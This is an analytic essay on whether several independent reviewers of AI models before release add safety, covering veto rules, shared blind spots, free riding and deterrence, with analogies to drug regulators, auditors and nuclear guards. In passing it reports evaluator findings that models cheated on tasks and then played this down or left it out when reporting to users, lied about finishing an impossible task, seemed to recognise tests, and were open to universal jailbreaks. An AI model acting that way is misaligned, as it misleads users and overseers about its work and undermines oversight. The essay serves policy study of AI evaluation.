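If any one of the three reviewers can stop a release, about 85% of the stops are mistakes, and developers would soon learn to treat a stop as probably wrong. Requiring two of the three to agree catches slightly more dangerous models than a single reviewer does and wrongly stops far fewer safe ones. But it misses 18 of the 50 dangerous models, compared with three when any one reviewer can stop a release.

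### Choosing between the rules

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied this trade-off in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares two ways organisations choose projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, a single approval is enough, and a project that one office turns down can go to another. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones. Which does better depends on how common bad projects are and how much they cost. In 1988 Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis to committees, where the number of votes required can fall between one and all.

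An any-one veto over AI releases is a hierarchy in their sense, since a model needs every reviewer's approval. In the example, moving from two-of-three to the any-one veto catches about 14 more dangerous models per thousand and wrongly stops about 231 more safe ones, or about 16 for each extra catch. So the stricter rule is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 16 times as much harm as holding back a safe one.

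The ratio is surely far above 16 for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it may well be below 16 for one that makes fraudulent emails slightly more convincing, so there is no obvious reason to use one rule for both. The cost of a wrongful stop also varies a great deal. A developer may clear up a false alarm with two days of retesting, or may lose a month of sales.

Majority rules also make sense only when the reviewers look for the same thing. If two reviewers test whether a model can help with hacking and a third tests whether it can help with biological weapons, the third could find a serious danger and be outvoted under a two-of-three rule because the other two saw nothing wrong in their own tests. Reviewers who cover different subjects each need to be able to raise an alarm without the others' agreement.

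All of this assumes that reviewers try just as hard when they know others are checking, which would not hold if some of them free ride. It also assumes that reviewers can block a release, which most cannot. When reviewers can only advise, the formula gives the chance that at least one of them finds the danger, but the developer may still release the model.

### When every reviewer misses the same thing

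Now suppose that 30% of the time something hides the danger from all three reviewers. Each one still catches 60% of dangerous models overall, which means that each catches six out of seven of those that are possible to catch. Detection with three reviewers becomes

0.7 × [1 − (1/7)³] ≈ 69.8%

| Reviewers, any of whom can stop a release | Detection if errors are independent | Detection with the common blind spot |
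|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 70.0% |

Each reviewer is as good as before, but the third now adds just over one percentage point to detection, which cannot exceed 70% however many reviewers are added.

The blind spot also weakens the case for the any-one veto. With the blind spot, the two-of-three rule detects 66.1% of dangerous models, less than four percentage points below the veto. If false alarms remain independent, the veto adds about 126 wrongful stops for each extra dangerous model it catches, up from 16 without the blind spot. Someone worried about pandemics might still accept that tradeoff, but looking for a different kind of reviewer would be better.

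Suppose the first two reviewers share the blind spot and the third doesn't, but is only half as good, catching 30% of dangerous models of every kind. Detection is then 78%. The weaker reviewer, using a different method, adds over nine percentage points, compared with one point for a good reviewer who repeats what the others did.

The 30% is as invented as the other figures. But there are several reasons to think that the real number is well above zero.

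### Sources of common blind spots in AI testing

**Shared benchmarks.** Reviewers often give a model the same questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 55.5% on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. SecureBio also tested the model and got 53.5% on its Virology Capabilities Test, which seems to be largely the same set of questions. The close scores suggest that both ran the test competently, but they are not evidence that the test measures the right thing. If it doesn't, both reviewers will make the same error.

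Hacking tests overlap too. Anthropic reported five hacking benchmarks for Claude Opus 5 in July, and three of them (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench) also appear in the GPT-5.6 results. Shared tests let people compare models from different companies, but a flaw in one can affect every review that uses it. OpenAI replaced one of its own tests of AI research ability after finding that some of the problems were impossible to solve under the test conditions. Other reviewers using that test would also have underrated the model.

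**Limited access.** Reviewers who get the same restricted version of a model miss the same things. SecureBio had about a week in April with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI says differed slightly from the model customers got. UK AISI let GPT-5.5 process up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) for each simulated network, and the model's hacking results were still improving at that limit. Reviewers who set lower limits would all underestimate the model.

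Access to the model's written reasoning matters even more. UK AISI tested whether automated monitors could spot GPT-5.6 doing unwanted things while it worked on a legitimate task. Monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable than those that also read its reasoning. In its reasoning during another test, GPT-5.6 often described its strategy as cheating, then played this down or left it out when reporting to the user. Five outside teams could all miss this if they saw only the final reports.

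**Information from the developer.** METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, no longer trusted its main measurement for GPT-5.6 because the model cheated so often. Instead, METR considered other test results and incident reports shared by OpenAI, and concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. That may be correct, but METR's judgement would not account for anything missing from OpenAI's incident reports.

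Developers also influence what reviewers look for. For some of the biological red-teaming of GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the prompts and marking criteria. For the rest, outside experts wrote the criteria, which then had to fit OpenAI's classification of biological risks. OpenAI prefers red-team firms that have worked on many of its launches, because they already know how its safeguards work. These firms can start quickly, but over years of this work they have also learned to see the risks as OpenAI does.

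A reviewer who reads only documents depends entirely on the developer for information. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that system card with earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, to judge how open and checkable they are. (CAISS, a centre at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, is unrelated to CAISI.) The comparison is useful, but it didn't involve testing the models, so it can't reveal a danger that Anthropic overlooked.

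If a model behaves better when it seems to be under examination, every reviewer who runs an obvious test will get the same reassuring result. Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, checks for this by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. It found such signs in 22.1% of samples from GPT-5.5, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. In one set of tests that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose, the figure was 52%. The model did not do badly on purpose, but it suspected a test so often that it is hard to know whether it would behave as well when it did not.

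Reviewers got differing results when they measured how often GPT-5.6 suspected it was being tested. Apollo found signs of suspicion in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but cautioned that a lower figure may only mean that the model has stopped writing its suspicions down. The 43% is about twice what Apollo reported for GPT-5.5 in April, presumably because the model version or the tests were different. OpenAI used a broader measure of how often a model thinks about being graded or monitored, and found a slightly higher rate in GPT-5.6 than in GPT-5.5. UK AISI found awareness of testing in 3.2% of samples in one evaluation and 9% in another.

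OpenAI partly solves the problem of models recognizing tests by having a new model write the last reply in real conversations that people had with an earlier model, which makes the test look like ordinary use. GPT-5.6 showed almost no sign of thinking about being graded in these replays. This method avoids the problem best, but only the developer has the conversations. Outside reviewers therefore can't use it without the developer's help, and privacy rules limit how much help the developer can give.

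Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that testers tend to imagine a user like themselves, a healthy adult who is comfortable with technology. They think this is why companies keep finding out about harms to children and old people only after release. They support this with cases but did not measure how much testers miss, and they discuss different harms from the ones government testers look for. But reviewers in hacking or biology could easily miss the same risks as each other too, because a small number of specialists move between the companies, the institutes and the testing firms.

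### How often medicines regulators disagree

Medicines offer much better data on second opinions, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) separately decide on many of the same drugs. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki et al., 2020) examined 107 applications and found that the agencies reached the same verdict on more than 90% of them. When they differed, it was most often because they drew different conclusions about whether the drug worked, and next most often because the company had given them different data. Staff of the two agencies did the study, and they had some interest in showing that the agencies agree.

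A high rate of agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that the second review is nearly pointless. In the earlier example, two independent reviewers with the 60% and 10% figures would agree on 80.5% of models. If they had the 30% blind spot in common, they would agree on 82%. The second reviewer adds 24 points of detection in the first case and under nine in the second, but an outsider could hardly tell the two cases apart from the rate of agreement. The rates are close because most models are safe and most reviewers pass them, so these easy cases account for most of the agreement.

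Agencies can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* covers cancer drugs that the FDA approved first, through its faster procedures. In 19 of 28 later European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials but differed from the FDA on at least one part of the analysis. Only 5 of 18 Australian approvals matched the FDA's in full. The European and Australian regulators evidently did some analysis of their own. But these counts leave out drugs that the second agency refused, which are the cases that would show a second reviewer catching a problem the first had missed.

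*New drug submissions in Canada* describes five drugs for which Health Canada and the EMA considered the same information. The outcomes differed for two of them, as the companies withdrew their applications in Canada while Europe approved the drugs. Five drugs is a tiny sample, and a company may withdraw an application for commercial reasons.

Timing also complicates the comparison. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* reports that European approval typically came about 12 months after American approval. A reviewer who decides a year later may have new trial results or reports of side effects, so some of the apparent value of a second opinion comes only from later information. The lag varies a lot, and Project Orbis, in which several countries review a cancer drug together, aims to shorten it. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* reports an average gap of only about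 a month for all drugs that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023.

Drug agencies probably share fewer blind spots than AI reviewers do. They often read the same trials, but they have their own statisticians and can refuse to approve a drug until the company produces the data they want, whereas UK AISI and CAISI rely on developers to provide data voluntarily.

### What system cards credit to each reviewer

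For AI models, the best public evidence of which reviewer finds which flaws is in the system cards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the weakness of the American testing centre, claims that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list "multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI, and none from CAISI". If this is right, it suggests either that the American review adds little to the British one or that what it adds is not made public.

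The claim is correct for GPT-5.6, whose card never mentions CAISI. It also seems right for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though the only evidence is the lack of a headed section on CAISI's work. It would be wrong as a general claim about 2026, because OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which was released in April, has two sections on CAISI.

| Reviewer | Credited with, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Credited with, GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
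|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No broad increase in dangerous biological abilities; slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.3-Codex | Not mentioned |
| UK AISI | Completed a 32-step simulated network attack in 1 of 10 attempts | Completed it in 7 of 10; universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round; no clear sabotage of safety research unless the model was placed in a task where sabotage had already begun |
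| Irregular (security firm) | Solved 7 of 11 long hacking scenarios; weak at avoiding detection | Again 7 of 11; found unknown flaws in widely used software |
| SecureBio | At or near the top on expert biology questions | Record scores on several biology tests; poor judgement about risk |
| Apollo Research | Lied about finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples | No substantially higher risk of scheming than earlier models |
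| METR | – | Too much cheating for a reliable measurement |

Transformer's claim about "vulnerabilities" doesn't hold for CAISI's record as a whole. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the centre with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined the flaws to take control of the user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. On a strict reading, the claim could still hold for the GPT-5.5 card also, because CAISI's entries there describe what the model can do and don't include a way round its safeguards.

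CAISI's absence from the July card also doesn't show that it found nothing in GPT-5.6. The administration had told it to stop publishing in June, and it may have reported to OpenAI or the White House in private. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the government took the model offline, and that the results had little influence. Resources probably matter too. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, apparently even when a government loan to CAISI is included.

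The GPT-5.6 card also has the clearest recent example of an additional reviewer finding something important. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and 0% after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. Four private red-team firms also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI says that before launch it dealt with everything they found. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours, and some let the model carry out long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks it knew about, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

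Anyone who had stopped after the first five testers would have been too confident in those safeguards. Skill and method are more likely to explain the difference than special access, since the private firms could also see the monitoring system's reasoning and how it classified each message, although only UK AISI is described as having the policy's exact wording. But OpenAI doesn't report how many universal jailbreaks the private firms found, or whether UK AISI's were new, so readers can't tell from the card how much of the institute's work repeated theirs.

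Reviewers also differed on GPT-5.6's cheating. METR called the rate unusually high. In UK AISI's hacking tests, the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples, slightly less than GPT-5.5's 15%. Both findings can be true because the tasks and counting methods differed. A developer with only one of these reviews would have learned either that cheating was a serious new problem or that it had declined slightly.

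OpenAI wrote all of these summaries and decided what to include. Results from small tests are also unreliable. In the April card, GPT-5.5 succeeded in one of ten attempts at the simulated network attack, and in the July card it succeeded in two, apparently on the same simulation. A difference of that size between two reviewers' results would mean very little.

Developers could settle much of the question of what another review adds by publishing how many separate problems each reviewer found and how many they had in common. Ecologists use such counts to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one team finds ten jailbreaks, another finds eight, and four are the same. The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%, so if the teams searched independently, its eight finds are probably about 40% of the total. The total would then be about 20, of which the teams have found 14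 and missed about six. If the teams tend to miss the same jailbreaks, the true number is higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards give no such counts.

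## How reviewers' effort changes when others also review

The detection figures so far assume that reviewers work just as hard when others are testing the same model. But a team that knows UK AISI has spent a week attacking a model's safeguards has less reason to spend a week doing the same, and UK AISI's staff might reason the same way about other reviewers. Economists call this free riding.

Reviewers can put in somewhat less effort when others also review without making overall detection worse. To match a single reviewer who catches 60% of problems, two independent reviewers need to catch only about 37% each, and three need to catch only about 26% each.

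### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game in which one person's sacrifice is enough to benefit a whole group. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that many people could report. One report would be enough, but if everyone expects someone else to make it, nobody does.

To apply this to AI, suppose that n reviewers each decide whether to review a model thoroughly or skim it, without seeing what the others do. A reviewer gives up k to review thoroughly. If nobody is thorough, each reviewer expects to lose L, which is the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the harm the reviewer would suffer if the danger were missed. One thorough review is enough to find any danger, and k is less than L.

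A lone reviewer always does the work, because paying k is better than losing L. With several reviewers, let q be the chance that any one of them skims. A thorough reviewer pays k for certain. A reviewer who skims loses L only if the other n − 1 all skim as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1). If everyone else were certain to be thorough, skimming would be the better choice, and if everyone else were certain to skim, being thorough would be. In the equilibrium where all reviewers behave alike, the two choices cost the same:

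k = L × q^(n−1), so q = (k/L)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody is thorough is q^n, or (k/L)^(n/(n−1)). If a thorough review costs a tenth of the expected loss, the results are:

| Reviewers | Chance that each one skims | Chance that nobody is thorough | Average number of thorough reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 56.2% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
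| 10 | 77.4% | 7.7% | 2.3 |

Going from two reviewers to ten adds only about half a thorough review on average, and it makes it nearly eight times as likely that nobody does one. Diekmann points out that this equilibrium gives the players very little, and here each reviewer's expected cost is still k, the same as if it always did the review itself.

The chance that every reviewer skims rises quickly as thorough reviews become more expensive relative to the loss. If k is half of L, two reviewers both skim 25% of the time, and five all skim 42% of the time. A run of harmless models could raise this chance even if budgets stay the same, because reviewers who come to believe dangerous models are rare will expect a smaller loss from skimming.

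The game also has equilibria in which one reviewer always does the work and the others never do. These avoid the problem entirely and require only one review, but the reviewers have to settle in advance who does it.

In experiments, people seem to volunteer somewhat more often than the equilibrium formula predicts, though still less often in larger groups. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, also gets a more hopeful result by assuming that people dislike not knowing how likely others are to act. In that model, adding members to a small group may still make it less likely that anyone volunteers, but in larger groups some people always volunteer, so the work is certain to get done.

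### When free riding should be weak

Reviewers can free ride on each other only if their work overlaps. If one team tests for hacking and another for biological weapons, neither can leave its work to the other, so each is in the position of a lone reviewer.

Concern for reputation also encourages thorough review. Suppose a reviewer that skims expects to lose a further amount R because people may learn that it missed a danger, regardless of what the others found. If R is greater than k, the reviewer will be thorough no matter how many others review the model.

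If reviewers work in turn and can see how thorough the earlier ones were, the last one will review the model thoroughly whenever nobody else has, so the model is guaranteed one thorough review. But the earlier reviewers can foresee this and leave the work to the last one, who has the least time before launch.

The assumption that one thorough review finds everything is too optimistic for AI. When a careful team misses 40% of dangers, a second careful team has more reason to try than if the first had found everything, because there are still dangers to find.

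Reviewers can also make only a partial effort. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models this by letting each reviewer choose how much effort to make. Each makes less as the team grows, but whether the team becomes less reliable depends on how much effort it takes to reduce misses. If every halving of a reviewer's chance of a miss takes the same amount of effort, extra reviewers make no difference, because they divide up the effort that one would have made alone. If each further halving takes more effort than the last, adding reviewers makes the team more reliable, even though each does less. If each takes less effort than the last, adding reviewers makes the team less reliable.

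Obvious flaws in an AI model take little effort to find and subtle ones take a lot, which probably favours having more reviewers. But a team must first build a test environment and learn how the model behaves, and it may hope that somebody else will do that work.

### Reviewers with different aims

These reviewers all want someone to find the danger, but government agencies may have other aims. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models what happens when they do. In the model, a political principal, such as a president or a legislature, decides how many agencies should handle the same task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose what policy to pursue or how hard to work.

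Ting finds that giving several agencies the same job can help a principal whose aims differ from theirs. It helps less if even one agency's aims are fairly close to the principal's, and several agencies may then do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. A second agency may also be unnecessary if the principal can take the job away from the first.

CAISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to models, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos for its own cyberattacks, so a president who wanted blunt warnings about hacking risks might reasonably hesitate to rely on either one alone. But if CAISI already wanted to give such warnings, adding the NSA would help less and might lead CAISI to put less effort into its own review. Nobody outside the government knows the agencies' aims well enough to say which case applies.

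UK AISI answers to a different government, so the better comparison is with several overseers watching one body. In *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, Gailmard studies legislators who can each investigate the same agency at a cost, and who all learn what any one of them finds. For some levels of cost, they investigate less than would be best for them as a group.

Governments that keep their test results secret can still free ride on each other. If British testers find a flaw and the developer fixes it, American users get the fix even if no American official reads the British report. This kind of free riding would show up more in budgets than in how individual testers behave. CAISI's budget is much smaller, as one would expect if the US were relying on the UK, but there is no evidence that anyone set it for that reason.

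A reviewer may also avoid learning too much. Bentz's *Information Acquisition and Crowding Out in Regulatory Hierarchies* considers a monopolist regulated by both a state and a federal agency. If the federal agency wants something different and relies on the state agency's information, the state agency has a reason to investigate less, because its ignorance keeps the federal agency from interfering. An AI evaluator might also investigate less if it expected its findings to trigger a ban it thought unjustified. The directive against Fable 5 makes that fear easier to understand, although there is no sign that any evaluator has acted on it.

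### Three ways extra guards can reduce security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could backfire, and gave three reasons.

The first is a common failure, in which one part brings down the whole system. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but every extra engine also adds to the chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. Each extra guard likewise adds to the chance of an insider working for the attackers. At a Stanford panel, CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan told how Indira Gandhi's security service added guards after she received death threats in 1984. One of the new guards was a cousin of Beant Singh, her favourite guard. The two men arranged to be on duty together and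 shot her. An extra AI reviewer could cause a comparable disaster by leaking the model or a working jailbreak, which is a different problem from a blind spot the reviewers share.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, another name for free riding. His third is overcompensation, which happens when people take more risks because they feel better protected. A plant manager with more guards may start more dangerous projects, and an AI developer that expects five outside teams to test its safeguards may do less testing of its own.

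For shirking, Sagan used an example in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. With six guards, nobody is any use. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that milder assumptions give very different results. He tried having each extra guard reduce the others' effectiveness by a proportion, first 15% and then 5%. The table combines the guards using the formula for independent reviewers:

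| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 15% per extra guard | Bunn: each loses 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps under all three assumptions. Whether a fourth helps depends on the numbers assumed, and Bunn points out that no public data show which numbers are right. He finds Sagan's version less plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people running those sites evidently don't think that having six guards makes all of them useless.

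Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Guards at some American plants had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they had no hope of winning, and Bunn expected reinforcements to make them more willing to fight. But he also noted that hasty hiring can lower standards and that overtime tires existing staff. These concerns apply well to AI, because a new review body does not add specialists if it hires them from the other reviewers.

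In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation. Common failures made security worse. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not make security worse in the end, though it aggravated the common failures. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security either, but managers kept adding risky facilities until the guards could barely cope.

In the simulation, security recovers from shirking because managers keep hiring guards until it does. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards are only 70% as effective as normal when there are 20% more of them, so the enlarged force has just 84% of its normal strength. It doesn't fully recover until it is about 70% larger than normal. A government that added one AI reviewer and stopped there would not get this recovery.

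Real cases are hard to interpret. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman discusses NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside-down. More than 100 people had reviewed it, and Norman suspects that nobody noticed the mistake partly because there were so many reviewers. He may be right, but the reviewers may also have all worked from the same wrong drawing, and nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have done better.

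### Joint financial audits

Financial auditing provides better evidence, because some companies have two auditors and others have one. In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company's accounts and both sign the audit report.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, used a theoretical model to show that pairing a big audit firm with a small one can produce less precise evidence than a single audit, because the firms free ride on each other. The finding was a problem for the European Commission's 2010 suggestion to pair one of the four largest firms with a smaller one, which was meant to weaken the big firms' hold on the market.

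France has required joint audits since 1966. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) compared French companies with others in Europe and found that the French companies paid higher audit fees but had lower audit risk, roughly the risk that an auditor approves accounts that are wrong. They interpret the higher fees as payment for extra work. They also measured quality by how readily auditors issue a going-concern opinion, a warning that a company may not survive, and those results supported joint audits too.

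This is evidence against the idea that free riding ruins joint audits, but it has weaknesses. Higher fees could pay for duplicated work or better work. Auditors who are more willing to issue warnings may catch more failing companies or raise more false alarms. French companies also differ from other European companies in ways besides the number of auditors they have.

Other measures are less favourable to joint audits. French companies' discretionary accruals look much like those of other European companies. These accruals are the parts of reported profit that depend on managers' judgement, which makes them easy to manipulate. French companies may also be more likely to narrowly beat an earnings target, which often suggests that someone has adjusted the figures. The French evidence links joint audits more firmly to higher fees than to higher quality.

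Denmark abolished its joint audit requirement in 2005. One argument for abolishing it was that managers could play one auditor off against the other. French auditors have more protection from this because companies appoint them for six-year terms. AI developers could try the same tactic by quoting the more reassuring of two evaluators. An evaluator that needs the developer's invitation to test the next model is in a weak position to object.

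### How far this applies to AI evaluators

Joint auditors issue a single shared opinion, while AI evaluators usually write separate reports using partly different methods. Free riding should therefore be weaker in AI testing than in auditing, at least when the public can see who found what. For example, people would notice if a developer reported in its system card that UK AISI had found no serious jailbreak and a student found one the next week.

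The GPT-5.6 review fits this, since UK AISI searched hard for jailbreaks even though private firms had tested the same safeguards. But UK AISI is well funded and its name is on the results, so one would expect it to free ride less than most reviewers.

Reviewers have less incentive to be thorough when their findings stay secret. If a model that the NSA has tested turns out to be dangerous, outsiders will not learn whether the agency missed the danger, reported it or never looked for it. Officials with clearance may know, and could apply some pressure. Back-checks, in which a second team repeats a sample of the reviews, would add more pressure.

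Publishing results under evaluators' names can distort effort in another way. A dramatic jailbreak gets far more attention than a careful search that finds nothing, so evaluators who care about their reputations may prefer the tests most likely to produce a headline. A search that finds nothing is also hard to judge unless the team reports how many hours it spent and what it tried.

Bunn wanted to replace guesswork about guards with data from mock attacks on nuclear sites. A developer could similarly plant a known flaw in a test model and give the model to several teams, telling some that they were the only reviewers and others that they were one of five. The difference in how often the two groups found the flaw would measure free riding directly. The teams would have to believe it was an ordinary review, because people probably shirk less when they know they are in an exercise, as Bunn warned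 about guards.

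## Whether overlapping review deters careless developers

A developer that expects a tough review may do more careful work before any reviewer sees the model. This deterrent effect could prevent more harm than the reviews themselves, but it is hard to observe. When reviewers find nothing wrong, the prospect of review may have made the developer more careful, or the reviewers may just be bad at finding problems.

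### When cutting corners pays

The usual model of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, apply the idea to auditing, with the example of a hospital that checks whether its staff are snooping in patients' records. For an AI developer, cutting corners pays if

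gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer could skip a month of safety testing to launch before a rival, and the penalty if caught is four times the gain. If one reviewer would detect the shortcut 20% of the time, the expected penalty is 0.8 times the gain, so the developer still benefits on average from taking it. A second, independent reviewer with the same detection rate raises the chance that at least one notices to 36%. The expected penalty is then 1.44 times the gain, so the developer loses on average. But if the second reviewer misses exactly the same cases as the first, detection stays at 20% and the second review adds no deterrence.

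| Reviewers | Chance of detection | Expected penalty, if the penalty is 4 × the gain | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 0.8 × the gain | 5 × the gain |
| Two, independent | 36% | 1.44 × the gain | 2.8 × the gain |
| Three, independent | 48.8% | 1.95 × the gain | 2.05 × the gain |
| Two with the same blind spot | 20% | 0.8 × the gain | 5 × the gain |

The second reviewer makes a difference here only because the developer was close to the threshold. One reviewer would be enough to deter the developer if the penalty were ten times the gain, while even three would not be enough if it were only twice the gain.

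Deterrence depends on how good developers think the reviewers are, so the reviewers' reputation matters as well as their skill. The NSA could deter a lot of carelessness with a mediocre classified test if developers believed it was good.

The formula also assumes that careful developers are never penalised. If each reviewer wrongly penalises a careful developer 10% of the time, deterrence depends on how much more likely a penalty becomes when the developer cuts corners. With one reviewer, the difference is 10 percentage points. With two, it is 17 points, because detection rises to 36% but false alarms rise to 19%. Four times 0.17 is 0.68, which is below 1, so cutting corners is again worthwhile for the developer even with two reviewers.

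A government could also keep the same number of reviewers and raise the penalty to more than five times the gain. This seems cheaper, but a company can't pay more than it has, and Blocki and colleagues point out that harsh punishment also does harm, such as creating a fearful workplace.

Heavier penalties can also lead inspectors to check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one AI system answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. At the game's mixed equilibrium, a heavier penalty for misbehaviour reduces checking and leaves the rate of misbehaviour unchanged. The paper is about training AI models, and the equilibrium is not generally stable, but the reasoning also applies to regulators. An agency that believes a huge fine has deterred misbehaviour will find it hard to justify a large inspection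 budget.

### Separate penalties and rules against stacking

The calculation so far assumes that the developer pays one penalty, however many reviewers catch it. If each of the two bodies can impose its own penalty of four times the gain, the expected total is 0.8 + 0.8, or 1.6 times the gain, whether or not the reviewers are independent. Two reviewers with the same blind spot still catch the developer only 20% of the time, but it pays twice when they do. Separate penalties can therefore make a second reviewer useful for deterrence even if it finds nothing the first one missed.

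Governments often try to avoid stacking penalties, because it can seem unfair to punish a company several times for one mistake. In 2018 the US Justice Department told its lawyers to coordinate with other authorities and to consider what a company is already paying federal, state, local or foreign bodies for the same misconduct. This policy against "piling on", as lawyers call it, still allows several penalties where the misconduct is bad enough, and it does not bind state attorneys general or the European Commission.

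In the example, a strict rule of one penalty per mistake lowers the expected total penalty from 1.6 to 1.44 times the gain if the reviewers are independent, which is still enough to deter. The reduction is small because independent reviewers both catch the same shortcut only 4% of the time. If they share a blind spot, the total falls to 0.8 times the gain, which is too little to deter. So the rule does little harm when reviewers use different methods. It may even help, since a developer facing five fines for one problem has more reason to hide it.

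### What a developer could lose in late 2026

Most of the bodies that test models before release cannot fine anyone, so any penalty has to come from somewhere else.

| Consequence | Size | What triggers it | Can it follow from a pre-release finding alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the developer's duties, including refusing access or giving false information | No, though the finding may be evidence of a breach |
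| EU restriction, withdrawal or recall | Loss of the EU market | A decision by the Commission | Mostly applies after the model is on sale |
| California civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing or false documents, unreported incidents, or breaking the developer's own safety framework | No, unless the developer then breaks its own framework |
| New York civil penalty, from 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Breach of similar duties | No |
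| Export-control order | Lost sales until the government lifts it | A national security judgement | Yes |
| Loss of federal contracts | Varies | Mostly the agency's discretion | Yes |
| Prosecution for lying to federal reviewers | Up to five years in prison | A knowing lie about something important | No |
| Bad publicity | Varies | Publication | Yes, if anyone publishes |
| Lawsuits | Damages | Usually later harm | No |

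Illinois's law is of the same general kind as California's and New York's, so similar reasoning should apply there.

The maximum European fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. Even if a developer expected the maximum fine and a 36% chance of detection, the fine would deter only shortcuts worth less than about four days' revenue. Launching a month before a rival could easily be worth more. California's maximum is smaller, at $1 million, which a company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns in under an hour. California's penalties are also less certain, because the Justice Department has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court.

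The fines also mostly punish dishonesty and missing paperwork. A developer that adopts a weak safety framework, follows it and describes it truthfully faces little risk of penalties under California's law. The risk is higher if it promises thorough tests and then skips them, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less.

Forced withdrawal is a much bigger threat: Anthropic lost about eighteen days of Fable 5 sales to one. But no published standard defines how bad a flaw must be before the government acts. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a quarrel about military uses of its models, not because of careless testing. If a company can face such a penalty however careful it is, other developers may conclude that they should stay on good terms with officials, which would not necessarily improve their testing.

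Publicity seems to be a weak deterrent, at least for flaws in safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though its system card reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks. It presumably judged that a delay would be worse than the embarrassment.

### How developers can avoid the penalty

A second reviewer strengthens deterrence only if the developer must undergo both reviews. Suppose a strict reviewer detects 30% of shortcuts and a lenient one detects 10%. If both examine the model independently, together they detect 37%. If the developer can choose between them, it picks the lenient one and detection falls to 10%.

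Banks have switched regulators while under scrutiny. Countrywide Financial, an American mortgage lender, changed its legal status in 2007 so that the Office of Thrift Supervision would become its regulator. Its previous regulators had been scrutinising its property appraisals and had criticised a risky type of mortgage it sold.

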